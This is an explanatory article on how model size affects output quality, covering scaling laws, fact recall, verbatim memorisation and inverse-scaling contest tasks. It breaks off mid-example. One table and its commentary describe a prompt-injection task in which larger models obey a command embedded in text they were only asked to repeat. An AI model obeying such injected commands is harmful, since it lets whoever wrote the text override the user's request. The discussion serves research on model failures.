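# Does a Larger Language Model Improve on Every Measure of Output Quality?

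## Parameters, prediction loss and the separate measures of quality

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values it learns from a large amount of text during training. Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, so a "70B" model has 70 billion. Sizes rose quickly once researchers found that larger models predict text better. The models trained for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had up to 1.5 billion parameters. By 2022 the largest models had more than 500 billion, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Larger models also tend to answer more questions correctly. But the main stage of training rewards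 a model only for predicting text, and people judge its output on many other qualities.

### How a model predicts text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To continue a sentence, the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers that multiply and add them using the parameters, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

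Nearly all current models use the transformer design. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector separately. In the standard proportions, the parameter count is roughly 12 × (number of layers) × (width)², where width is the length of the vectors. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.47 billion parameters. The embedding table, which assigns each vocabulary token its starting vector, adds about 80 million more. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the count because the trends were cleaner without them, while other researchers include them. The choice seems to matter little, since Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting parameters in *Small-Scale Experiments* and got a reasonable trend from each.

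A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. Google's GLaM has 1.2 trillion total parameters but needs relatively few operations for a model of that size, so its total is not directly comparable with a dense model's parameter count.

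Training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in the training text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the penalty and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The average penalty is the training loss, also known as cross-entropy, and lower is better. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, about the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens.

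After pre-training, post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from pre-training. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, evaluated OpenAI models with extra training on model-written samples that human raters had scored highly. They also evaluated two kinds of post-trained model from Anthropic. One kind had learned to give, without any special prompt, the outputs that the original model gave when prompted to act as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. The other had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict human preferences and the language model learns to earn high scores from it. All these methods can change how a model answers without necessarily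 changing its parameter count.

### The scaling law and the compute rule

Loss falls with size along a regular curve, and researchers fit formulas to the curve, which they call scaling laws. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words can follow "She opened the". The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate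 all five constants from finished training runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that the formula lacks theoretical support.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimates of the constants turned out to be wrong, partly from rounding and partly because their fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula:

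L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With training text fixed at one trillion tokens, this formula gives a loss of 2.26 for a model of 1 billion parameters, 2.06 for 10 billion and 1.97 for 100 billion. The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by only 0.09. Without more text, no increase in size could bring the loss below 1.90. The figure for 100 billion is an extrapolation well beyond the model sizes in the data, and the constants are uncertain (the standard error on 2085.43 is 1293), so the pattern of shrinking gains is more reliable than the second decimal place of the losses.

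The companion to the scaling law is a rule for the cost of training:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of 6 by adding up the operations needed for each token. Running one token through a dense model takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. The rule leaves out a part of the attention step that needs more operations as the model processes longer text at once, but this part was small for most models in their study. A model of 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. If the number of operations is fixed, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens.

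The additive formula treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that its errors grow when a model has far too much or too little text for its size. They raised the sum of the two penalty terms to a fitted power, which cut the average error from 5.17% to 0.70% on three runs larger than any they had used for fitting. Under both versions, adding parameters never raises the predicted average loss, so neither can show whether larger models get worse at something specific.

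### Why average loss can fall while a task gets worse

Suppose that a larger model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 on 95% of the text and rises from 2.0 to 2.5 on the other 5%. The average falls from 2.0 to 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 1.835, but on that 5% the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token drops from 13.5% to 8.2%. The loss on that text could rise to 5.8 before the average returned to 2.0. The larger model would do worse on a task that resembles that text, even though its average training loss is lower.

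A model could improve at predicting every kind of text and still do worse at a task, because the most likely continuation is often not the answer the user wants. People write down misconceptions, and a model that predicts text better learns more exactly how often they do. McKenzie and colleagues argue that text prediction can actively train models into bad behaviour on some tasks. They ran a public contest for cases of inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models grow, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions.

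The best data on how common such cases are come from *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, and found that error averaged over 17 tasks followed the loss closely. From smaller runs that used a twentieth of the computing power, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, but they found errors on individual tasks hard to predict. The 17 tasks were also a favourable selection, because they included a task only if some model of 154 million parameters had already beaten chance on it by 10 percentage points.

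Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks from that project and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 61% included tasks with noisy results, no trend or sudden jumps in performance, as well as tasks where performance declined. Some of the irregularity came from the test set-up rather than the models. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved smoothly in another project's, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. A good average can therefore include many tasks that do not improve predictably.

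### Separate qualities of output

"Quality" covers several properties that evaluators can measure independently. Seven of them matter most for the question of size.

| Quality dimension | Example of good performance |
|---|---|
| Factual recall | The model names the capital of Burkina Faso with no source in the prompt. |
| Reasoning | It works out the total price of four tickets after a 15% discount. |
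| Following the prompt | Asked to copy a sentence exactly, it keeps the spelling mistake. |
| Abstention | Asked for the birthday of an invented person, it answers that it does not know. |
| Fairness | It gives two identical job applications the same rating when only the names differ. |
| Variety | Ten requests for a short story bring ten different plots. |
| Brevity | It answers a yes-or-no question in a sentence. |

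None of these measures of quality appears as a separate term in the training loss, and some of them conflict. A model that declines every question makes no factual errors but is useless for recall, and a model that always gives the single most probable answer may be accurate but lack variety. An evaluator who reports a single score has decided, perhaps unintentionally, how much each measure counts.

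### Shapes of the curve

Plotting a quality score against parameter count can give several shapes. The percentages below are invented to illustrate them; higher is better.

| Shape | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Diminishing returns | 40 | 60 | 66 |
| Plateau | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Inverse scaling | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| U-shaped scaling | 60 | 45 | 65 |
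| Inverted-U scaling | 45 | 65 | 50 |

Size is plotted on a logarithmic scale here, as in most of the literature, so even "steady gain" means that each equal step up in score requires ten times as many parameters. The names also assume that the vertical axis shows performance. If it shows loss or error, the shapes are inverted, and a U means that the model first improved and then got worse.

Someone who tested only the two smaller models in the table could not tell inverse scaling from U-shaped scaling. In practice, several of the contest tasks that McKenzie and colleagues had selected for inverse scaling became U-shaped when other researchers tested them on PaLM, a family of Google models. On another task, performance instead improved with scale at first and then declined. A reported reversal therefore applies to the range of sizes tested and may not hold outside it.

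A plateau can also mislead. The line will be flat if every model scores near chance or near 100%, whatever the models can do, or if the models are too alike. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, appeared to have no trend in one of the projects that Lourie and colleagues compared, because the models there covered too narrow a range of loss. The meaning of a plateau also depends on the horizontal axis. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) plots the loss of the Pythia models, an openly released family, against the number of training tokens. The small models levelled off as training data increased, while the one with 12 billion parameters kept improving, which if anything is evidence in favour of larger models.

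### Isolating the effect of size

Two models that differ in parameter count usually differ in other ways too, and published comparisons vary considerably in how well they account for this.

The most informative experiments train models of several sizes from scratch on the same data, as Gadre and colleagues did with their 104 models. Holding the data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the general recipe constant makes it much easier to attribute a difference in output to size. Holding the data constant also makes loss easier to interpret. Lourie and colleagues report from earlier research that models trained on the same text tend to have equal capabilities when their loss is equal.

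An experimenter comparing models of different sizes must decide whether to give each one the same number of training tokens or the same computing budget, and the two choices answer different questions. When Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the budget, loss fell with size and then rose again, because the budget allowed the largest models too few tokens. Small models are also very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An experimenter who tries only a few settings is therefore likely to tune the small models poorly and overstate the effect of size. The experiments are also limited by cost, since researchers outside the largest companies can rarely afford to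 train big models repeatedly. Gadre and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion parameters.

Released models of one family come next. They are easy to obtain and cover larger sizes, and they share a maker and most of a design. They may still differ in at least three respects:

- *Data.* Developers commonly train small models on far more tokens per parameter than would minimise loss for the training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The small members of a family can therefore be closer to their best than the large ones, which makes size look less useful than it is.
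- *Distillation.* A developer may train a small model to imitate the outputs of its larger sibling. The small model's score then partly reflects what the large one learned.
- *Post-training.* The sizes may have had different example answers, different human feedback or different amounts of reinforcement learning, and companies seldom publish the details.

Post-training can have a large effect. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models with downloadable parameters whose base models (the versions before post-training) predicted text equally well. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose over time about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), probably because of advances outside pre-training, chiefly in post-training. A family's base models are therefore usually better evidence about the effect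 of size than the chatbots made from them.

Comparing models from different makers is the weakest way to study the effect of size. In 2022 the obvious models to compare were GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Gopher, with 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat all three on a large range of tasks. Anyone comparing those four models by size alone might have concluded that more parameters make a model worse. Loss is also unreliable for comparing models from different makers, since its value depends on the tokenizer, and the choice of test text can reverse which of two training datasets looks better.

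Plotting loss against release date also doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, even for models from one company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. More parameters, better data and better training methods could each have contributed.

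Comparing models from several makers is more useful when each model family has its own curve. McKenzie and colleagues plotted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind this way, and on most of the winning tasks, performance fell with scale in the majority of families. A quirk of one company's data would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But they measured scale by training compute, which rises with both parameter count and training tokens, so their curves are only indirect evidence about parameter count.

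## How added parameters store more facts and rare skills

The case for larger models is strongest for factual recall. A model can work out that 17 × 6 is 102, but it can only know the year a particular museum opened if it stored that year during training, and storage takes parameters. Similarly, a small model may never acquire some rare skills, however much text it trains on. A drawback of the extra capacity is that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word.

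### How many facts a parameter can hold

Researchers measure stored information in bits. One bit can identify one of two equally likely possibilities, and ten bits can identify one of 1,024. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year between 1500 and 2025, which takes about 9 bits to store.

Researchers can measure how many bits a network can hold by training it on invented facts with random answers, which it can get right only by memorising them. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used facts with the same form as (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that got every one right. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. At about 14 bits per fact, the dataset held 700,000 bits, and the smallest network that memorised it had about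 321,000 parameters, so it stored 2.2 bits per parameter. Across their six largest datasets, the figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19.

Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter using invented biographies, while *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) put the figure for GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store about 220 million founding years if it used its parameters for nothing else. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also found that capacity rises in proportion to parameter count, in both 1-layer and 12-layer networks.

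Basareh and colleagues found that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width. This is compatible with direct proportion to total parameters because the embedding table needs a row for every entity. As the datasets grew, the layers needed few extra parameters, but the table's share of the total rose from 25% to 99%. Real models have a fixed vocabulary and split most names into several tokens, and the experiment does not show whether the exponential growth would continue under that restriction.

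A network fills to capacity only after seeing each fact many times. In the biography experiments, networks stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. Many facts in ordinary training text appear only a few times, so a real model probably holds much less than these figures suggest. *How much do language models memorize?* reports that once the data exceed a network's capacity, the total it memorises stays constant and it retains less about each item.

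### How facts share the same parameters

A capacity limit alone does not determine which facts a model will lose. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer an explanation based on how networks represent concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's vectors. A space with K dimensions has only K directions at right angles to one another, but a language model must represent many more concepts. It therefore uses directions that are nearly at right angles, of which there are vastly more. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

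The argument then runs in five steps.

1. When the model retrieves a fact, it gets that fact's own signal plus some interference from other facts whose directions overlap with it. Two random directions in K dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√K, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 for a million. This overlap sets the noise level.
2. The number of usable dimensions grows with the parameter count N, in proportion to N^v, where v is at most 1. More parameters therefore mean less noise.
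3. A fact that appears in the training text with frequency f has a signal of strength f^u. The model recalls the fact only if the signal exceeds the noise, that is, if f^u > 1/√K.
4. A few facts are very common and most are rare. If the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^−z, the model recalls every fact down to a rank proportional to K^(1/(2uz)) and loses the rest. Smith and colleagues estimated z at 1.23 from 65,026 scholarly concepts.
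5. Facts about a widely studied topic appear more often. If S is the number of published works on the topic, frequency rises as S^w, where w is below 1 because new papers bring new facts as well as repeating old ones.

Together these steps make the recalled share of a topic's facts proportional to N^(v/(2uz)) × S^(w/z). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The share cannot go below 0 or above 1, so Smith and colleagues pass the sum through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends:

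recall quality = σ(α log₁₀ N + β log₁₀ S + γ)

The logistic function was chosen for convenience, and the theory does not require it. Nobody can check u, v and w individually using recall scores, because only their combinations affect the result. A good fit is therefore consistent with the superposition account but does not rule out others.

### Recall measured across model sizes

To test the formula, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex index, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of 8,913 references. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the accuracy of these details by the relevance of the reference to the topic. For the main fit the researchers used 16 dense models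 of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families:

recall quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here N is in billions. Near the middle of the curve, ten times the parameters raises quality from about 0.32 to 0.68, while a topic ten times rarer lowers it from about 0.56 to 0.44. To make up for the rarer topic, a model would need about 2.0 times the parameters (10^(0.46/1.48)). Straight lines through the same scores are less steep because they also cover the flat ends of the curve. They give a gain of about 0.22 for ten times the parameters and a drop of about 0.08 for a topic ten times rarer, so the model would need about 2.3 times the parameters.

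Average quality in the Llama models rose from 0.08 at 1 billion parameters to 0.32 at 8 billion and 0.61 at 70 billion (Llama 3.1), but only to 0.64 at 405 billion. The smallest model mostly produced templates. Eight of its nine political science references were to a single book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The papers that the 8-billion model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion base model. Because the papers cover the same set of topics, this difference supports the idea that frequency matters.

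Size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variance in the 384 scores (16 models on 24 topics), with size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency adding 18. Fits within single families explain 74% to 94%, but they use one average score per model. The same kind of fit across all 16 models explains 79%, so restricting the comparison to one family helps less than it first appears. The families also contain few sizes. Qwen and Mistral have three each, and a straight line can easily fit three points well. Differences in training probably explain much of the remaining variance. For example, the 8-billion-parameter models from Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05.

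The number of published works is only a proxy for frequency in the training data, which the researchers could not inspect. It also doesn't separate how often a topic's facts recur from how many facts there are. The test covers one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, but the service never certified a fabricated reference as real in a comparison with 301 human ratings by four reviewers.

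Li found a similar pattern with a broader quiz of 1,311 questions on history, geography, founding dates, researchers and other subjects. Across 93 open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance. The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts, at 29.7 points in the fourth of seven difficulty levels, compared with 7.2 in the easiest and 2.2 in the hardest. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did.

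However, Li's method of choosing questions exaggerates the effect of size. He used six increasingly capable models to sort the questions into levels, and discarded the roughly 15% that a weaker model answered correctly but a stronger one missed. Models that often decline to answer also score lower than their knowledge warrants.

Li found that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew hardly any more facts than older ones of the same size. Recall improved by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it had improved as quickly as reasoning scores have for models of a fixed size, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. Better training methods have let small models catch up with older large ones at reasoning, but seem to have done little to increase the number of facts they hold.

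Adding parameters is still an inefficient way to store the rarest facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but either size is far larger than any model in the study. They recommend letting the model look up facts on such topics.

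### Why small models miss rare skills

Skills also compete for space in a network. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a small model can fail to learn a rare task even with unlimited training data. They start from the scaling law, in which unlimited text removes the data term but leaves the size term. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model of 1 billion parameters could never get its loss below 2.17, whereas a model of 10 billion reaches 2.06 after a trillion tokens. The larger model must therefore be predicting something that the smaller one never will. This assumes that the formula holds well outside the range of the data used to fit it, and Huang and colleagues use it only as motivation.

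To find out what the smaller model misses, they trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. Each task depends on several features of the input, and a network's width limits how many features it can represent. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to the task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and the features of each task contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features will use all of them for the common task, and it needs room for a fifth to start learning the rare one. More data of the same kind would not help, because the four-feature network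 has reached its optimum. The same network could learn the rare task if it trained on that task alone.

The researchers also traced how this happens during training. A batch with examples of a rare task moves the parameters slightly towards learning it. In a narrow network, the common examples that follow move the parameters back before the next rare batch arrives, so the network repeatedly learns and forgets the rare task. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which they produce only weak updates and progress on the rare task survives. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missing examples at once. The narrow networks lost nearly everything they had learned about the task between these batches, while the wide ones built on what they had kept.

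They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with two invented tasks mixed in. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. The other was modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of these tasks. They also solved examples they had not seen in training, so they had learned a rule as well as individual answers. In the model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often conflicted with the direction needed for the comparison task. At 1 billion parameters, the average overlap was close to zero.

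The language-model runs used a finite amount of text, so the claim about unlimited data still depends on the simple networks and the scaling law. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or small models with very long training. Their results also suggest that a developer who wants a model to learn a particular rare task may find it cheaper to add examples of the task than to add parameters.

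### Robustness to unusual tokenization

Larger models also cope better with text that the tokenizer has split in an unusual way. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but other splits can represent the same characters. The word "time" could be a single token, or "t" followed by "ime". Models train almost entirely on the standard splits. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, gave models the same prompts with randomly chosen splits in 27 languages and measured the relative drop in score. They compared three sizes of Qwen3:

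| Test | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA (short answers to reading questions) | 14.6% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 21.1% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (multiple-choice knowledge) | unreliable | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| Multi-ARC (multiple-choice science) | unreliable | 8.5% | 7.2% |

The smallest model often failed to follow the instructions on the multiple-choice tests, so its results there mean little. Everywhere else, the drop shrank as size increased. On MGSM it shrank even though accuracy with standard splits stayed between 44% and 46%. Ghosh and Jyothi see diminishing returns to size, which fits the MLQA figures, but on MGSM the improvement was larger from 8 to 14 billion parameters than from 4 to 8 billion.

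Three models from one family are weak evidence for a general trend, and model family mattered more than size. The drop averaged 23.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.4% for Qwen3 8B across six tests. It also varied widely by language, and English was among the less affected.

### Memorising facts without linking them

A model with room to store each fact separately may be under less pressure to find what the facts have in common. For *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues invented eight entities, arranged them in a tree of categories and gave entities in the same category shared properties. They mixed sentences about these entities into the continued training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. One entity had an extra property that the training text never mentioned for its closest relative. The researchers measured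 how readily each model extended this property to that relative, compared with properties of entities from other categories.

With the same amount of data, larger models generally showed a weaker preference for the category, and the larger Pythia models memorised the individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a small model saves space by representing the category, while a large one has room to store every pair.

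Whether this counts as worse output is debatable. The training text does not establish whether the relative has the extra property, so a model that does not extend the property to it has made no factual error. Larger models generalised better in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where a rule did determine the right answer. The result matters most to people who add specialist material to a large model and expect it to draw inferences about related cases.

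### Verbatim memorisation of training text

A model that can store more facts can also store more text word for word, including private information and copyrighted material. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) studied this in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The model with 12 billion parameters had memorised 95.6% of the sequences that the model with 70 million had, but these made up only 19.7% of its total. The larger model had therefore memorised about five times as many sequences, with about 170 times the parameters.

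The increase can be much steeper for a particular text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how many passages from *The Great Gatsby* can be extracted from Llama 2 models. A passage counted as extractable if the model, given 50 tokens, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 50 with no more than five token edits. The number of extractable passages rose from 240 at 7 billion parameters to 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion, or about 39% of those tested. Extraction from Wikipedia also rose with size in the OLMo 2 family, but only to 2.57% of sequences at 32 billion parameters.

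Released models of different sizes may also differ in how they were trained, but *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained under the same conditions. The smaller models again reproduced less text verbatim.

Some of the apparent memorisation is just good prediction, because a capable model can complete many conventional phrases without having seen them before. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 10-token continuations from Wikipedia. It reproduced 7.5% of those in its training data, but also 1.8% of comparable ones outside it. About 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore a false positive. Larger models predict better, so this error could exaggerate how much more they memorise than smaller ones. *A Prior-Aware Metric for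 Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) corrected for predictability and found that genuine memorisation still increased with size, though it generally made up a smaller share of the text that larger models could reproduce.

Training data and methods can matter as much as size. Models rarely memorise passages with few duplicates in the training data, according to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025). *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of several books, but that models of all sizes reproduced little or nothing of some other books. Models of similar size from other developers often reproduced much less than Llama did.

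Developers can also train a model to avoid verbatim recall. *Apertus* (2025) used a method called Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training penalty so that the model does not learn long passages as unbroken sequences. It inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, into the training data up to 128 times each. Neither the 8-billion-parameter nor the 70-billion-parameter model showed any verbatim memorisation of them.

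## When learned patterns override the task in the prompt

A prompt can call for something other than its most likely continuation. Suppose a user asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". The right answer is "heavy", but in ordinary text the next word is almost always "fonder". With increasing size, a model usually memorises the phrase more strongly and also responds more strongly to the instruction, so its answer gets worse if the first effect grows faster than the second.

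Some invented numbers show how this can happen. In a small model, the memorised phrase might make "fonder" 3 times as likely as "heavy", while the instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 6. If these are the only two options, "heavy" has a 67% chance. In a larger model, the phrase might make "fonder" 100 times as likely, while the instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 20. "Heavy" then has only a 17% chance, even though the larger model responds more strongly to the instruction.

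*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style overview, similarly attributes inverse scaling to cases where the wrong answer is the more probable text, which larger, more confident models then produce consistently. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses memorization to estimate a model's size, based on how accurately the model continues well-known passages.

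### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Much of the early evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie and colleagues ran in two rounds. Entrants submitted a dataset of at least 300 text-completion problems, an argument that the task mattered, and a plot of results for GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. They also paid workers to answer a sample of at least 50 problems from each winning dataset, and the workers agreed with the official answers 98% to 100% of the time. This check mattered because an entrant could otherwise produce inverse scaling by swapping the labels on true-or-false questions.

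The organisers awarded third prizes to all 11 winners and gave no second or grand prize, partly because many entries did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use. The organisers also proposed four causes for the declines.

| Proposed cause | Dataset | What the model should do | What it may do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence that contains an error | Correct the error |
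| Strong prior | Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word | Give the usual ending |
| Strong prior | Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Use the ordinary meaning |
| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument: if P then Q; not Q; so not P | Reject it, as people often do |
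| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating sequence | Continue the sequence |
| Distractor task | NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Answer as if "not" were absent |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Round to that many decimal places |
| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help answer a question | Pick a fact that repeats the prompt |
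| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation that follows several solved ones | Copy the latest answer |

A "prior" here is an expectation that the model learned in training. The four causes are interpretations of the results, and the contest did not test them separately. Prompt Injection fits its category least well. Loss on that task fell until training reached about 10²¹ operations and then rose, apparently because models had become good enough at following instructions to obey the injected command.

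The meaning of a decline also depends on where it starts. On NeQA, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, the smallest models scored about as well as random guessing, so they were not better at the task in any useful sense than the larger models, which consistently gave the wrong answer. But on Memo Trap and Redefine, small models started above chance. The largest fall was on Modus Tollens, where smaller models in most families scored near 100% and larger ones near 0%. However, the correct answer to every item is "Yes", so a model that always said yes would score 100% without using any logic.

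Training a model to follow instructions didn't reliably help. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in two post-trained families, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

### Memo Trap, NeQA and Hindsight Neglect

The "heart grow" example comes from Memo Trap, which has 936 items. The evaluator counts the answer as correct if the model gives "heavy" a higher probability than the other ending. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger. It rose slightly at the largest sizes of PaLM and of OPT, another family, but both still ended below chance. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model.

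NeQA consists of 300 multiple-choice questions, made by inserting "not" after "is" in questions from an existing test. For example, one question is "A beagle is not a type of", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Answering "pigeon" requires both the fact that a beagle is a dog and the negation. Small models could not handle the multiple-choice format and answered at random. Larger models handled the format and recalled the fact but missed the negation, so they chose "dog". In many model families, accuracy fell below chance after roughly 10²² training operations. Training operations are approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so a model trained on 300 billion tokens reaches that point at about 5.6 billion parameters.

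In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten solved examples before the question. Each describes a bet and its outcome, and states whether taking the bet was the right decision. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He loses, and the answer is that he decided wrongly. In all ten examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern:

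- David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5.
- The expected value is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70, so he should not have taken the bet.
- He happens to win $5.

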